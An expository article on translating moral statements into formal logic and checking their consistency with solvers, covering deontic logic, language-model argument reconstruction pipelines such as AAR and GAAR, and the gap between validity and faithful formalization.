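# Translating moral commitments into formal logic to check their consistency

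## From moral statements to formulas a solver can check

A moral commitment is a moral statement that a person accepts or a document asserts, either a general principle ("cruelty to animals is wrong") or a verdict on a single case. Philosophers and computer scientists can formalize a set of commitments by translating each sentence into a formula of a logical language. They then pass the formulas to a solver, a program that decides whether they can all be true together. The set is satisfiable if some situation makes every formula true, and inconsistent otherwise. If it is inconsistent, either the commitments contradict one another or the translation contains an error. The solver can also work out what else the commitments imply. People wrote the formulas by hand for decades, but language models now write many of them.

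Readers don't need software to spot a direct contradiction between two sentences. Conflicts among three or four statements, often including a fact about the world, are harder to explain. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) give one reason for translating language models' moral answers into logical statements, which is that people can notice an inconsistency by intuition and still struggle to state it precisely.

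Formalization also brings out consequences that nobody has yet considered. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of a citizenship statute into the logic behind the programming language Prolog. They argued that drafters could use such a translation to test rules before they come into force and to find unintended ambiguities, and credited both points to Layman Allen, who had made them in 1957. They found, for example, that the Act makes a newborn abandoned in the United Kingdom a citizen unless someone shows the contrary, but does not expressly state when citizenship begins. Their rule required a date, so they used the day the infant was found, since nobody may know exactly when the child was born. They conceded that this only approximated the Act, which they read as pointing to the day of birth. Their formula was therefore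 more definite than the statute, and some of its consequences came from the programmers' choices rather than the statute's text.

### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers have long looked for this kind of fit without software, through reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgments about cases to each other until they agree. Nelson Goodman first proposed the idea to justify the principles of logic, and John Rawls applied it to ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. On the usual account, a person may narrow a principle that condemns too much, or abandon a judgment that conflicts with a principle that seems right on other grounds. A principle may also apply to cases on which the person had no view, and they can then accept or reject the judgment it implies.

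A solver can do the checking in this process by finding a clash or deriving the new verdict, but a person must still choose what to give up. Consistency is also a weaker condition than reflective equilibrium, because unrelated opinions can be consistent without any of them supporting another. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020), which applies proof software to legal argument, describes the end point as one where the principles logically entail the particular judgments. Rawls's preferred "wide" version also requires people to weigh rival principles and the arguments for them, and a satisfiability check contributes little to that.

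A person can also respond to an apparent clash by denying that it exists. *Elenchus* (2026), a system that builds a knowledge base through dialogue, allows this response. It records a position as a set of commitments and a set of denials. When someone claims that the position is incoherent, the respondent can retract an item or contest the claim. Contesting the claim is often right when the commitments have been formalized, because the clash may exist only in the formulas.

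### Atoms, connectives and satisfiability

A dinner guest believes that one ought not to cause serious animal suffering that is easily avoidable. The guest also thinks that eating the roast on the table is permissible and, because of a promise to the host, even obligatory. We assume that eating the roast causes serious animal suffering and that this suffering is easily avoidable.

An atom is the smallest symbol in a formalization and stands for one simple statement or property. The dinner example uses three: *e* for "I eat the roast", *s* for "I cause serious animal suffering" and *v* for "that suffering is easily avoidable". Connectives combine atoms into larger formulas: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). The two facts about the roast become *e*→*s* and *e*→*v*. By convention, a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so *e*→*s* counts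 as true whenever the guest doesn't eat the roast.

An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom. *Z3*, De Moura and Bjørner's tutorial on the solver of that name, gives the standard definitions. A formula is satisfiable if at least one interpretation, called a model, makes it true. It is unsatisfiable if it has no model, and valid if every interpretation makes it true. For example, *e*∨¬*e* is valid, and *e*→*s* is satisfiable but not valid. The formula *e* ∧ ¬*s* ∧ (*e*→*s*) is unsatisfiable because the guest cannot eat the roast and cause no suffering if eating it causes suffering.

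Validity and satisfiability are two sides of one test. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Now take premises *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and a conclusion *c*. The conclusion follows if no interpretation makes all the premises true and *c* false, in other words if

(*p*₁ ∧ … ∧ *p*ₙ) → *c* is valid.

The negation of the conditional (*p*₁ ∧ … ∧ *p*ₙ) → *c* is *p*₁ ∧ … ∧ *p*ₙ ∧ ¬*c*. So *c* follows from the premises *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ exactly when the premises and ¬*c* are inconsistent. A program that can detect inconsistency can therefore also check whether a conclusion follows.

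The dinner example is small enough to check by hand. Three atoms allow eight interpretations. The two facts eliminate the three in which the guest eats but at least one of *s* and *v* is false. Suppose the guest in fact causes no serious and easily avoidable suffering, ¬(*s*∧*v*). That eliminates two more, and *e* is false in the remaining three, so ¬*e* follows and the guest does not eat the roast. A solver reaches this conclusion by adding *e*, the negation of the conclusion, and finding that no interpretation makes all the formulas true.

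If the premises are already inconsistent, adding any ¬*c* leaves them inconsistent, so by this test every conclusion follows, including absurd ones. Anyone who wants to derive consequences from a set of commitments must first check that the set is satisfiable.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

The formula ¬(*s*∧*v*) does not yet capture the guest's principle. It means that the guest does not cause such suffering, whereas the principle is that the guest ought not to. People break their obligations, so "it ought to be that *p*" cannot imply *p*. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and related notions, therefore adds operators that apply to whole formulas. O*p* means that *p* is obligatory. The other two operators follow by definition:

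- P*p* = ¬O¬*p*: *p* is permitted if there is no obligation to avoid it.
- F*p* = O¬*p*: *p* is prohibited if there is an obligation to avoid it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme back to William of Ockham and Leibniz, and calls the definitions natural but open to dispute. Calling an act permitted in this sense means only that it is not prohibited. It does not imply that anyone has authorized the act or that the act is a good idea.

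With the operators in hand, the whole example reads as follows (the labels F1 and F2 mark facts and have nothing to do with the operator F):

| Label | Statement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | I ought not to cause serious animal suffering that is easily avoidable. | O¬(*s*∧*v*) |
| A2 | I may eat the roast. | P*e*, that is, ¬O¬*e* |
| A3 | Having promised, I ought to eat the roast. | O*e* |
| F1 | Eating the roast causes serious animal suffering. | *e*→*s* |
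| F2 | That suffering is easily avoidable. | *e*→*v* |

Most readers will see a conflict here, because eating the roast would bring about what A1 rules out. The guest therefore ought not to eat it, O¬*e*, and A2 is the negation of O¬*e*. But deriving O¬*e* from A1 and the two facts requires a rule about how facts bear on obligations, which propositional logic lacks. A solver that handles only the connectives would treat O¬(*s*∧*v*), O¬*e* and O*e* as three unrelated atoms and return "satisfiable". Deontic logics add further rules but differ in which ones they include, and standard deontic logic is only the most studied of them.

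### What a solver returns

A SAT solver takes propositional formulas and looks for a model, an interpretation that makes all of them true. *Recent Trends in SMT and Z3*, a set of slides, gives an example with three rules for getting dressed: one must wear a tie or a shirt, anyone who wears a tie must also wear a shirt, and no one may wear both. The solver returns "sat" and a model, which is a shirt and no tie. When no model exists, it returns "unsat" and can supply a proof or a core, a subset of the formulas that cannot all be true together. A model describes a situation in which all the commitments hold, and if that situation looks bizarre, the formulas are probably missing something.

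A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver such as Z3 also handles arithmetic and certain other background theories. De Moura and Bjørner give the constraints *a* + *b* > 3, *a* < 0 and *b* > 0, which *a* = −1 and *b* = 5 satisfy. This is useful when a norm contains an age limit or a deadline. However, for richer languages, especially those with "every" and "some", no procedure settles all cases, and the solver may return "unknown".

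A solver can test for a clash of duties without any deontic operator. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses such a test to select moral dilemmas with no easy compromise as training material for a language model. A larger model extracted candidates from four classic works, including *Les Misérables*, and encoded each as a description of the situation and two duties. Z3 then checked whether the situation was compatible with each duty alone but not with both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

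The dinner example also passes the test. Let the situation be F1 and F2, and let the duties be what A1 and A3 require, ¬(*s*∧*v*) and *e*. The guest can satisfy A1 by leaving the roast or A3 by eating it, but no interpretation satisfies both. The test leaves out A2 because a permission doesn't require the guest to do anything. The solver checks only the encoding. In the DeepMind work, one model wrote both the situation and the duties, so a pass shows that the encoded duties conflict but leaves open whether the character in the novel really faced an unavoidable conflict.

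### The stages of a pipeline

In a full pipeline, a person or a language model first reconstructs the arguments in an ordinary text as explicit premises and conclusions, including premises the text leaves out. The translator picks the atoms and a target logic, meaning the formal language with its rules of inference, and decides how that logic will handle exceptions and duties that someone has already broken. Commitments that share no terms need bridge premises, such as F1 and F2 in the dinner example. The translator then writes the formulas, and someone tests their faithfulness, or how well they preserve what the original says, before the solver runs. If the solver returns "unsat", further programs search for the smallest groups of formulas that clash and the smallest repairs, and whoever holds the commitments decides whether to change a commitment, a factual premise or the translation. Early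 errors carry through to the end. If the translator uses different atoms for serious suffering in A1 and F1, the connection is lost and the result is a missed conflict, an inconsistency in the commitments that the formulas do not show. Using one atom for two different things can produce a false conflict, which the original commitments do not have.

### From hand-coded law to language models

The ambition to put moral reasoning into formal logic is old. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) quotes Leibniz's hope that disputing philosophers would one day sit down at their abacuses and say "Let us calculate". Ernst Mally published a symbolic logic of obligation in 1926, and Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work made deontic logic a field of its own.

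Researchers formalized law on computers before ethics, partly because statutes already look like rules. Sergot and colleagues chose the British Nationality Act because it was fairly self-contained and, when they began in 1983, had no case law to complicate it. They worked by trial and error. When they reached a later section on legitimacy, for instance, they had to replace "*x* is a parent of *y*" with "*x* is a parent of *y* on date *z*" in every rule that mentioned parents. They left vague phrases such as "good character" as conditions, so the program could conclude, for example, that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

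In machine ethics, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that robots should perform only those actions that software can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. In their example, set in an intensive care unit, a person would formalize an ethical code, then add general truths about time and action and particulars such as the hospital's floor plan. They expected this work to remain manual because machines would not be able to work directly with natural language "for the foreseeable future". Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, hand-coded versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts or stops it in a way that kills one person. Their program checked whether the five would still have survived if the harm to the one had not occurred. If not, the harm was a means to the rescue, and the doctrine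 of double effect forbids it. Other groups tried answer set programming, a rule language that allows for exceptions.

*A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) made the coding interactive. A philosopher adds a candidate formalization to a working theory, expecting it to fail at first, and has a proof assistant check whether the argument is valid, whether its premises are consistent, and whether it is circular. The philosopher, who still writes every formula, uses the results to guide the next attempt.

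Language models took over that part. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, explain why an act is wrong and translate the explanation into Prolog. A solver then tried to prove that the act violates a moral principle. If the proof failed or ended at a different principle, the program kept the facts that the solver had used, prompted the model for missing premises and tried again. One of their examples is "I crushed the frog", which falls under a principle about physical harm to animals. The model supplied the premises that a frog is an animal, that crushing is compression and that compression is a pushing force. No rule connected a pushing force with physical harm, but the solver accepted the match because the two phrases had a word-similarity score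 of 0.823, above the threshold of 0.5. The conclusion is sensible enough, but this step of the proof relies on word similarity, which could also match two ideas that a moral argument needs to keep separate.

By 2026, researchers were formalizing the models' own moral views. Nokhiz and colleagues asked a model three closely related questions under a single ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. Agents running on Google's Gemini worked with human annotators to translate the answers into modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, which includes deontic logic.

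## Reconstructing arguments with language models

People rarely list their moral commitments. They argue for a conclusion and leave out whatever they expect the listener to supply. Argument reconstruction restates such a passage as explicit premises and a conclusion, and fills in the implicit premises, which the speaker relied on without stating them. Betz and Richardson (2021), in *DeepA2*, use a short text that condemns destroying human embryos on the ground that it is wrong to intentionally kill innocent human beings. One reconstruction runs roughly as follows:

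- P1: Killing innocent human beings is impermissible.
- P2: Human embryos are innocent human beings.
- C: Killing human embryos is impermissible.

First-order logic can express this argument because it adds properties and the words "every" and "some" to the connectives of propositional logic. Let H*x* mean "*x* is a human embryo", F*x* "*x* is an innocent human being", G*x* "*x* must not be killed" and ∀*x* "for every *x*". Then ∀*x*(H*x*→G*x*) follows from ∀*x*(H*x*→F*x*) and ∀*x*(F*x*→G*x*).

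The argument is valid, but P2 appears nowhere in the text, and many opponents would dispute it. P1 also omits the word "intentionally", so it covers accidental killing. Betz and Richardson give a second reconstruction, which they consider equally legitimate. It replaces P2 with the conditional that if killing innocent human beings is wrong, so is killing a human embryo. Suppose the same speaker says elsewhere that an embryo is not yet a human being. This claim contradicts P2 but not the conditional, so whether a solver reports a conflict depends on which reconstruction it is given.

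A reconstruction has to be logically correct and fit the text, and these aims often conflict. Another of Betz and Richardson's examples concerns psychology experiments on animals. The original argument says that if the animal is not like us, there is no reason to perform the experiment, and if it is like us, we ought not to. The reconstruction concludes that the experiment is wrong either way. It changes "there is no reason to perform it" to "it is wrong to perform it" because the argument form requires the same result in both cases. The reconstruction therefore attributes the view that a useless experiment is wrong even to someone who thinks it is only useless.

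### Training on artificial arguments

The first language models trained for this kind of work learned from arguments that a program had generated. For *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) wrote 71 valid argument forms by hand and used software to fill them with phrases such as "sister of Anna". They used this Artificial Argument Corpus (AAC) to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to complete conclusions. In one test, the premises were that every philosopher is mortal and that Hermes is not mortal. After training on only three forms, the largest version they tried concluded that Hermes is not a philosopher in all 100 attempts, compared with two before the training.

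Every AAC argument states all its premises, so the model had nothing to reconstruct. The training also did not improve the model's performance on a separate test in which it had to choose an argument's missing premise from two candidates. Drawing a conclusion from given premises and working out an unstated premise seem to be different skills.

Betz and Richardson addressed the second skill with a new corpus, AAAC. For each example, they generated a complete valid argument and then wrote a text from it, leaving out premises or conclusions, adding irrelevant sentences and obscuring the logical form. Their model, ArgumentAnalyst, learned several ways to recover the argument from the text. In one, which they call the hermeneutic cycle, the model drafts a reconstruction, rereads the text in light of that draft and drafts again.

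On texts about unfamiliar subjects, a little over 70% of the reconstructions were valid. The rate was 84% to 88% for texts that stated everything, but only 40% to 49% for texts that left out at least two premises and an intermediate conclusion. Trying 16 routes for each text produced at least one valid argument for almost every text.

Some of those valid arguments were not the ones the text was meant to express. Among reconstructions whose conclusion differed clearly from the intended one, 68% were still valid. Betz and Richardson took this to suggest that the model can cope with texts that allow several interpretations. Some of these reconstructions may be legitimate alternatives, but a validity test cannot distinguish them from misreadings. Betz and Richardson also acknowledged that their framework could not check an added premise against the author's broader convictions, a check that a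 consistency test depends on.

### AAR: reconstruct, test, translate back

Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, took up real arguments. They wanted to find criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers that rest on false premises, and for this they needed every premise in the open. Their engine, which later work calls AAR, combines a language model with the solver Z3:

1. The model copies out the reviewer's conclusion and stated reasons word for word.
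2. It reads the paper under review and writes a full list of premises and a conclusion. It also translates them into first-order logic, with a key that records what each symbol means, and writes a proof.
3. It turns the formulas into a program for Z3, which tests whether the premises imply the conclusion. The model separately checks whether the proof is circular, meaning that the conclusion is already among the premises.
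4. If the argument is invalid or circular, the engine sends this result back to step 2 and the model tries again.
5. If the argument passes, the model translates the formulas back into English with the help of the key.
6. The model compares this English version with the original argument and judges whether it is faithful. If not, its explanation goes back to step 2.

The engine runs for at most ten rounds. Step 5 matters because the judge in step 6 sees an English version based on the formulas instead of the first draft. If a formula has dropped a qualification, the English version should lack it too, and the judge has a chance to notice the omission.

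Without the feedback loop, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, produced reconstructions that were mostly valid but often not very faithful. Of these, 89.5% were valid, and human annotators rated their faithfulness at 2.91 out of 5, where 3 meant that more than two minor details needed changing and 2 meant one or two major errors. With the loop, all the reconstructions were valid and the faithfulness rating was 4.47.

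One reviewer remarked that a paper's authors could have tried a less resource-intensive way of choosing prompts and that the results would be interesting. Without feedback, the model's reconstruction concluded that the authors should have tried it. To make this follow, the model added the premise that if the authors could have done something interesting, they should have done it. The argument was valid, but hardly any reviewer would accept that premise. With feedback, the reconstruction concluded only that the alternative would have been interesting to evaluate.

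Added premises cause relatively few problems in peer review, because many of them are conditionals that Ryu and colleagues could treat as trivially true and give no weight in one of their scores. In a moral argument, people often disagree about the added conditional itself.

### What GAAR changes

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to *ReviewScore*, extends the AAR engine to debate handbooks, newspaper columns and other general arguments. The new version is called GAAR, for generalized automatic argument reconstruction. On this material, AAR recast 80.6% of inductive arguments as deductive ones. An inductive argument generalizes from instances, so its premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Someone who argues that strict schools are bad for children because three of them made their pupils miserable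 has offered evidence, but need not think it proves the conclusion.

GAAR gives the model descriptions of argument types and a pattern for reconstructing each. One version uses four types: deduction, induction, analogy and abduction, which infers the best explanation of some facts. Another uses sixty everyday patterns, such as the appeal to expert opinion. Both versions still produce deductively valid arguments. For an inductive argument, the pattern lists the evidence and adds a premise that if the evidence holds, so does the generalization. Any doubt about the inference then becomes doubt about that premise. In their own work on climate engineering debates, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020, *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*) openly accept the consequence that if every argument is a deduction, any fault must lie in a premise, often an unstated one.

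GAAR also checks for fallacies before reconstructing an argument. The premises of one generated argument in its dataset are that if there are no objective moral absolutes, cultures will diverge widely on moral questions, and that cultures do diverge. The conclusion is that there are no absolutes. This is a formal fallacy, since cultures might diverge for some other reason. An engine that required validity would have to add a premise such as "if cultures diverge, there are no moral absolutes", which the speaker never said. GAAR leaves the argument invalid and skips the solver test. It still reconstructs an informal fallacy, such as a hasty generalization, as a valid argument with a weak premise.

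The faithfulness test needed work too. AAR had asked a single broad question, and many poor reconstructions passed. With that coarse test, 44.2% of reconstructions misstated a premise, 20.0% lacked an essential one and 48.3% contained an unnecessary one. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored these errors on arguments from the dataset's test set, and one reconstruction could have several. GAAR replaces the broad question with three criteria:

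- Accuracy: the premises and conclusion keep the meaning of the original.
- Completeness: no premise that the argument needs is missing.
- Parsimony: no premise is there that the argument does not need.

Finally, the solver removes premises that no proof of the conclusion uses. Before this pruning, 32.2% of reconstructions had at least one such premise. Pruning makes an argument easier to read, but it can delete something the speaker said and meant. A premise that is unnecessary in one argument may contradict a premise in another, so anyone collecting commitments should keep the pruned premises that come from the text.

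Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments to produce a dataset called Arguinas. More than half of the arguments came from language models and the rest from people. The average reconstruction has about eight premises. GPT-5.2 classified about 41% of the premises as implicit, so in a typical reconstruction GAAR has added about three premises that the text doesn't state. The implicit share rises to 52% for arguments from a 2010 debating handbook.

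### Why validity is cheap

Any argument becomes valid if one adds the premise "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". Let the stated premises be *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and the conclusion *c*. The added premise is

*q* = (*p*₁ ∧ … ∧ *p*ₙ) → *c*.

*c* follows from *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and *q*, so these premises are inconsistent with ¬*c*. The solver checks only for this inconsistency, regardless of what the sentences mean. For example, "The roast smells good, so promises do not bind" passes if the speaker also holds that if the roast smells good, promises do not bind.

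The conditional *q* is also the weakest premise that makes the argument valid. If adding some other premise *r* makes the argument valid, then *c* is true whenever *r* and all the stated premises are true, so *r* implies *q*. Any supplied premise stronger than *q* therefore attributes more to the speaker than validity requires, and only the text or the speaker can justify the extra part.

On the other hand, *q* adds very little. In logic, a conditional is true whenever its second part is true, so *c* alone implies *q*. If the speaker's conclusion *c* is already on the list of commitments, adding *q* cannot create a new conflict or consequence. *q* matters only if the speaker considers giving up *c*.

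The results for GAAR show that a perfect validity score is weak evidence of faithfulness. Ryu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare reconstructions in pairs and choose the more faithful one. The right-hand column gives the share of decided comparisons that each method won against the version of GAAR with four argument types, so 50% would mean the two methods did equally well.

| Method | Valid | Preferred to GAAR for faithfulness |
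|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to reconstruct, with extended thinking | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted to reconstruct, at its highest reasoning setting | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR without a faithfulness test | 100% | 25.3% |
| GAAR with sixty argument types | 100% | 46.5% |

AAR and the stripped-down GAAR always produce valid reconstructions but lose most of their comparisons with the full GAAR. GPT-5.2 without an engine produces valid reconstructions less often and comes close to a draw. The full GAAR is clearly better than AAR at preserving an argument's meaning, but its advantage over a strong model with a good prompt is mostly in validity.

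These scores show only which of two reconstructions the judge preferred, and the preferred one may still misrepresent the speaker. A human expert agreed with the judge in 89.2% of 120 sampled comparisons, so the preferences seem fairly reliable. The validity scores of 100% and 80.8% may also come from tests of different strictness, because the prompt for GAAR's solver step includes an instruction to add, before Z3 runs, any missing premise that the proof needs, whereas the prompt for scoring the two directly prompted models forbids additions.

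Validity and faithfulness diverged even more sharply in a further experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on Arguinas, and 95.0% of its reconstructions were then valid, compared with 25.8% for the ordinary version. Yet the judge found the ordinary version's reconstructions more faithful in 64.0% of decided comparisons. The training taught the model to produce valid arguments, but apparently also made its reconstructions less faithful to the originals.

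### How an added premise creates a conflict

Suppose someone says, "You shouldn't read your sister's diary. She'd be hurt if she found out," but thinks it is fine to vote against a friend in a secret ballot, although the friend would also be hurt to find out. Let *d* be reading the diary and *b* voting against the friend. Write H*x* for "someone would be hurt to find out about *x*" and W*x* for "*x* is wrong". The speaker accepts H*d*, W*d*, H*b* and ¬W*b*, which are jointly satisfiable.

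A model asked to make the diary argument valid might add the premise ∀*x*(H*x*→W*x*), meaning that anything that would hurt someone who found out about it is wrong. This gives W*d*, as intended, but also W*b*, so the solver reports that the speaker's commitments are inconsistent. The speaker never said that all such acts are wrong, so the contradiction is a false conflict introduced by the reconstruction.

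The narrow premise H*d*→W*d* avoids the problem, but it covers only the diary. A more plausible reading is that hurtful intrusions on someone's privacy are wrong. If I*x* means "*x* intrudes on someone's privacy", the premise is ∀*x*((H*x*∧I*x*)→W*x*). If reading the diary is an intrusion and casting a vote is not, this principle fits both verdicts, and it can also be applied to other cases, such as opening a friend's letters. But the speaker did not mention privacy, so the premise is a guess about their reasons, even if a good one.

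Ryu and colleagues record a real case of the same mistake. The text is an argument from a debating handbook: we allow contraception, abortion likewise prevents a potential human being from developing, and so we should allow abortion. GAAR first supplied two general premises: anything that prevents such development has the morally relevant property, and if two things have that property and we allow one of them, we should allow the other. The judge objected that these premises would also cover abstinence, which the speaker had not meant to discuss. A worse consequence is that a speaker who accepts contraception would have to accept forced sterilization, since it too prevents potential human beings from developing.

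The first attempt also wrongly used one symbol for both "we allow" and "we should allow", so a report of current practice could be mistaken for a moral claim. The second attempt used separate symbols and replaced the general premises with conditionals about contraception and abortion alone. The judge accepted it. The faithfulness loop worked as intended here, because a solver could no longer derive a view on sterilization from the speaker's premises.

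However, narrow premises can hide conflicts. Another reconstruction in Arguinas, of an argument for banning animal testing, includes the premise that if vivisection involves exploiting and torturing animals, animals are innocent, and advanced mammals feel pain and fear as we do and are used in vivisection, then vivisection is morally wrong. Someone could accept this and also accept that the dinner guest may eat the roast, and a solver would find no contradiction, because the premise applies only to vivisection. If the speaker's real objection is to making animals suffer for human benefit, the solver would miss a conflict. GAAR's judge is instructed to reject a general premise when the arguer intended a specific one. This is sensible for representing one argument, but it leaves fewer principles to test against other cases.

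### Improving an argument or reporting it

Reconstructing arguments is difficult partly because people do it for different purposes. In *Problems in Argument Analysis and Evaluation*, the philosopher Trudy Govier treats missing premises and charitable interpretation as problems in their own right. In one chapter, *A Dialogic Exercise*, the character Charmides wants the best possible case for a conclusion, so he is willing to add claims and evidence that strengthen it. Lysis wants to know how well this particular arguer's premises support the conclusion, and therefore considers what the arguer probably knows and believes. Another chapter, *A New Approach to Charity*, says that textbooks mostly recommend a strong principle of charity, and defends a more moderate one.

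Lysis's approach is the right one for testing someone's consistency, because a premise added only to improve an argument belongs to whoever added it, not to the person being tested. Strong charity can also hide the contradictions that the test should find. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller look for a valid formalization with a consistent and minimal set of assumptions. This is reasonable for understanding a single argument, but if an analyst applies it to everything a person believes and settles each ambiguity in favor of consistency, the formalization may remove a real contradiction before the solver runs.

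GAAR follows both approaches at different points. Inside the loop, it prompts the judge to be charitable and prefer the strongest sensible reading of an ambiguous passage. For the final comparisons, it prompts the judge not to reward a reconstruction for repairing the original's logic, and to penalize added premises that fill a gap the speaker left open. An engine that aims for the first standard will sometimes fall short of the second.

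*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model proposes the implicit premises, a separate parser and translator turn the sentences into formulas, and a solver-based reasoner tests whether the claim follows. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion.) The model that proposes a premise therefore cannot also adjust the formulas to make the proof work. This guards against some translation errors, but these may be a smaller problem than correctly translated premises that the speaker rejects. In GAAR, a human expert judged 99.0% of sampled sentence translations correct.

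The evaluation of that pipeline measures how well it selects the correct implicit premise, which assumes that there is one. In *Interpreting Enthymematic Arguments Using Belief Revision*, Georg Brun and Hans Rott use theories of how people revise beliefs to interpret arguments with unstated premises. They argue that this interpretation typically has no unique outcome, partly because interpreters can be more or less charitable. Their procedure includes rules for recording whether the argument's author accepts or denies each premise. A consistency checker can borrow this idea by labeling every premise as stated or supplied and running the solver on the stated ones first. If a contradiction appears only after a supplied premise is added, the next step is to ask the speaker whether they accept that premise.

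## What makes a formula a fair rendering of a sentence

A reconstruction produces a list of sentences, and the translator must turn each one into a formula. Most sentences have several candidate formulas. For example, let G*x* mean "*x* is guilty" and D*x* mean "*x* deserves punishment". "Only the guilty deserve punishment" then becomes ∀*x*(D*x*→G*x*), which allows that some guilty people don't deserve punishment. A hurried translator may reverse the arrow and write ∀*x*(G*x*→D*x*), which means that all the guilty deserve punishment.

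Philosophers of logic mostly choose between candidates by looking at arguments that contain the sentence. A formalization is correct if it makes no intuitively bad argument formally valid. It is complete if it makes no intuitively good argument invalid. Two short arguments are enough to separate four candidates:

- Bad: Only the guilty deserve punishment. Ann is guilty. So Ann deserves punishment.
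- Good: Only the guilty deserve punishment. Ben is not guilty. So Ben does not deserve punishment.

In the table, ↔ means "if and only if", and *r* is a single atom for the whole sentence.

| Candidate | Bad argument about Ann | Good argument about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| ∀*x*(D*x*→G*x*) | invalid | valid |
| ∀*x*(G*x*→D*x*) | valid | invalid |
| ∀*x*(G*x*↔D*x*) | valid | valid |
| *r* | invalid | invalid |

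Only ∀*x*(D*x*→G*x*) passes both tests. The atom *r* is correct because so little follows from it, and incomplete for the same reason.

A solver tests validity by looking for inconsistency, so an incorrect formula can produce a false conflict, and an incomplete one can hide a real conflict. A speaker may think that Ann is guilty but does not deserve punishment because she is a child. If the principle is written as ∀*x*(G*x*→D*x*), the solver would wrongly report a contradiction. Another speaker might want to punish Ben despite his innocence, which contradicts the principle, but if the principle is written as *r*, the solver would find no conflict.

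### Comparing situations instead of arguments

Another test of correctness is whether the formula is true in the same situations as the sentence. Brun (2023), in *Logical Forms*, applies both tests to "Beth was amused, because Alf ate asparagus ice cream". Suppose that Beth was amused (*p*) and Alf ate the ice cream (*q*), but something else amused her. The sentence is then false, while *p*∧*q* is true. The test by arguments also rules out *p*∧*q*, since that formula follows from *p* and *q* but the original sentence does not.

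Moral claims often use "because". If *w* means "it was wrong" and *h* means "it hurt her", a translator might write "It was wrong because it hurt her" as *w*∧*h*. Someone may think that the act was wrong and hurt her, but was wrong only because it broke a promise. This person denies the original sentence, and the denial is translated as ¬(*w*∧*h*). Their coherent view then becomes *w*∧*h*∧¬(*w*∧*h*), a contradiction.

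Brun also points out that nobody can judge a formula without its key. The formula *p*∧¬*q* is a good translation of "Lying is wrong, but staying silent is not" if *p* stands for "Lying is wrong" and *q* for "Staying silent is wrong". If the key swaps the two, the same formula means that staying silent is wrong but lying is not.

Testing a formula against particular arguments can show that it is incorrect, but not that it is correct, because every formula implies infinitely many others (*p* implies *p*∨*q* whatever *q* is) and no one can check them all. Comparing the situations in which the sentence and the formula are true can be completed, because one can describe whole classes of situations at once. For "All lies are wrong" and ∀*x*(L*x*→W*x*), two descriptions are enough. The sentence and the formula are both true if every lie is among the wrong acts, and both false if at least one lie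 is not.

### How much of a word's meaning belongs in the formula

"He murdered her, so he killed her" is a good argument, but it is invalid when formalized with one atom *m* for the murder and another atom *k* for the killing. Many logicians don't see this as a fault in the formulas, because the argument depends on the meaning of "murder" and not on logical words such as "and" or "every". They call such arguments materially valid and don't expect formulas to capture their validity.

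Baumgartner and Lampert (2007), in *Adequate Formalization*, reject this excuse. They argue that grammar does not reveal a sentence's logical form, so one can identify the form only by choosing a formula, which already requires a standard for good formulas. Logicians also accept some formulas that analyze ordinary words. Donald Davidson, for example, renders the action sentence "Cameron strolls through Bologna" as the claim that there is a stroll, that Cameron does it and that it takes place in Bologna. Baumgartner and Lampert see no principled reason to allow this analysis but not the analysis of "mother" as "woman with a child".

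Under one proposed criterion, a formula is correct and complete if and only if, under every interpretation of its atoms, it is true exactly when someone who understands the sentence would judge the sentence true. In a text with several statements, this must hold for each statement and for the text as a whole. If several equivalent formulas pass, the best is the one closest to the original wording.

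This criterion is demanding because it covers "every interpretation". The atoms *m* and *k* have four interpretations, and one of them makes *m* true and *k* false, which would be a murder without a killing. Nobody can say what else would be true in such a case. The usual practice is to ignore such interpretations, but Baumgartner and Lampert object that this changes the logic. For instance, if we exclude the interpretation in which *p* and *q* are both false, *p*∨*q* becomes a logical truth. They propose choosing atoms that are independent of one another. On a rough analysis, "He murdered her" becomes *k*∧*u*, where *u* means "he acted with malice". "He murdered her but did not kill her" then becomes *k*∧*u*∧¬*k*, which is a contradiction, just as the original sentence is.

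A solver allows interpretations that people would ignore. Given *m*∧¬*k*, it returns "sat" with a model in which there is a murder but no killing. A translator can also prevent this by keeping *m* and adding *m*→*k* as a separate premise. The separate premise has an advantage for checking moral commitments, because the speaker can see and dispute it.

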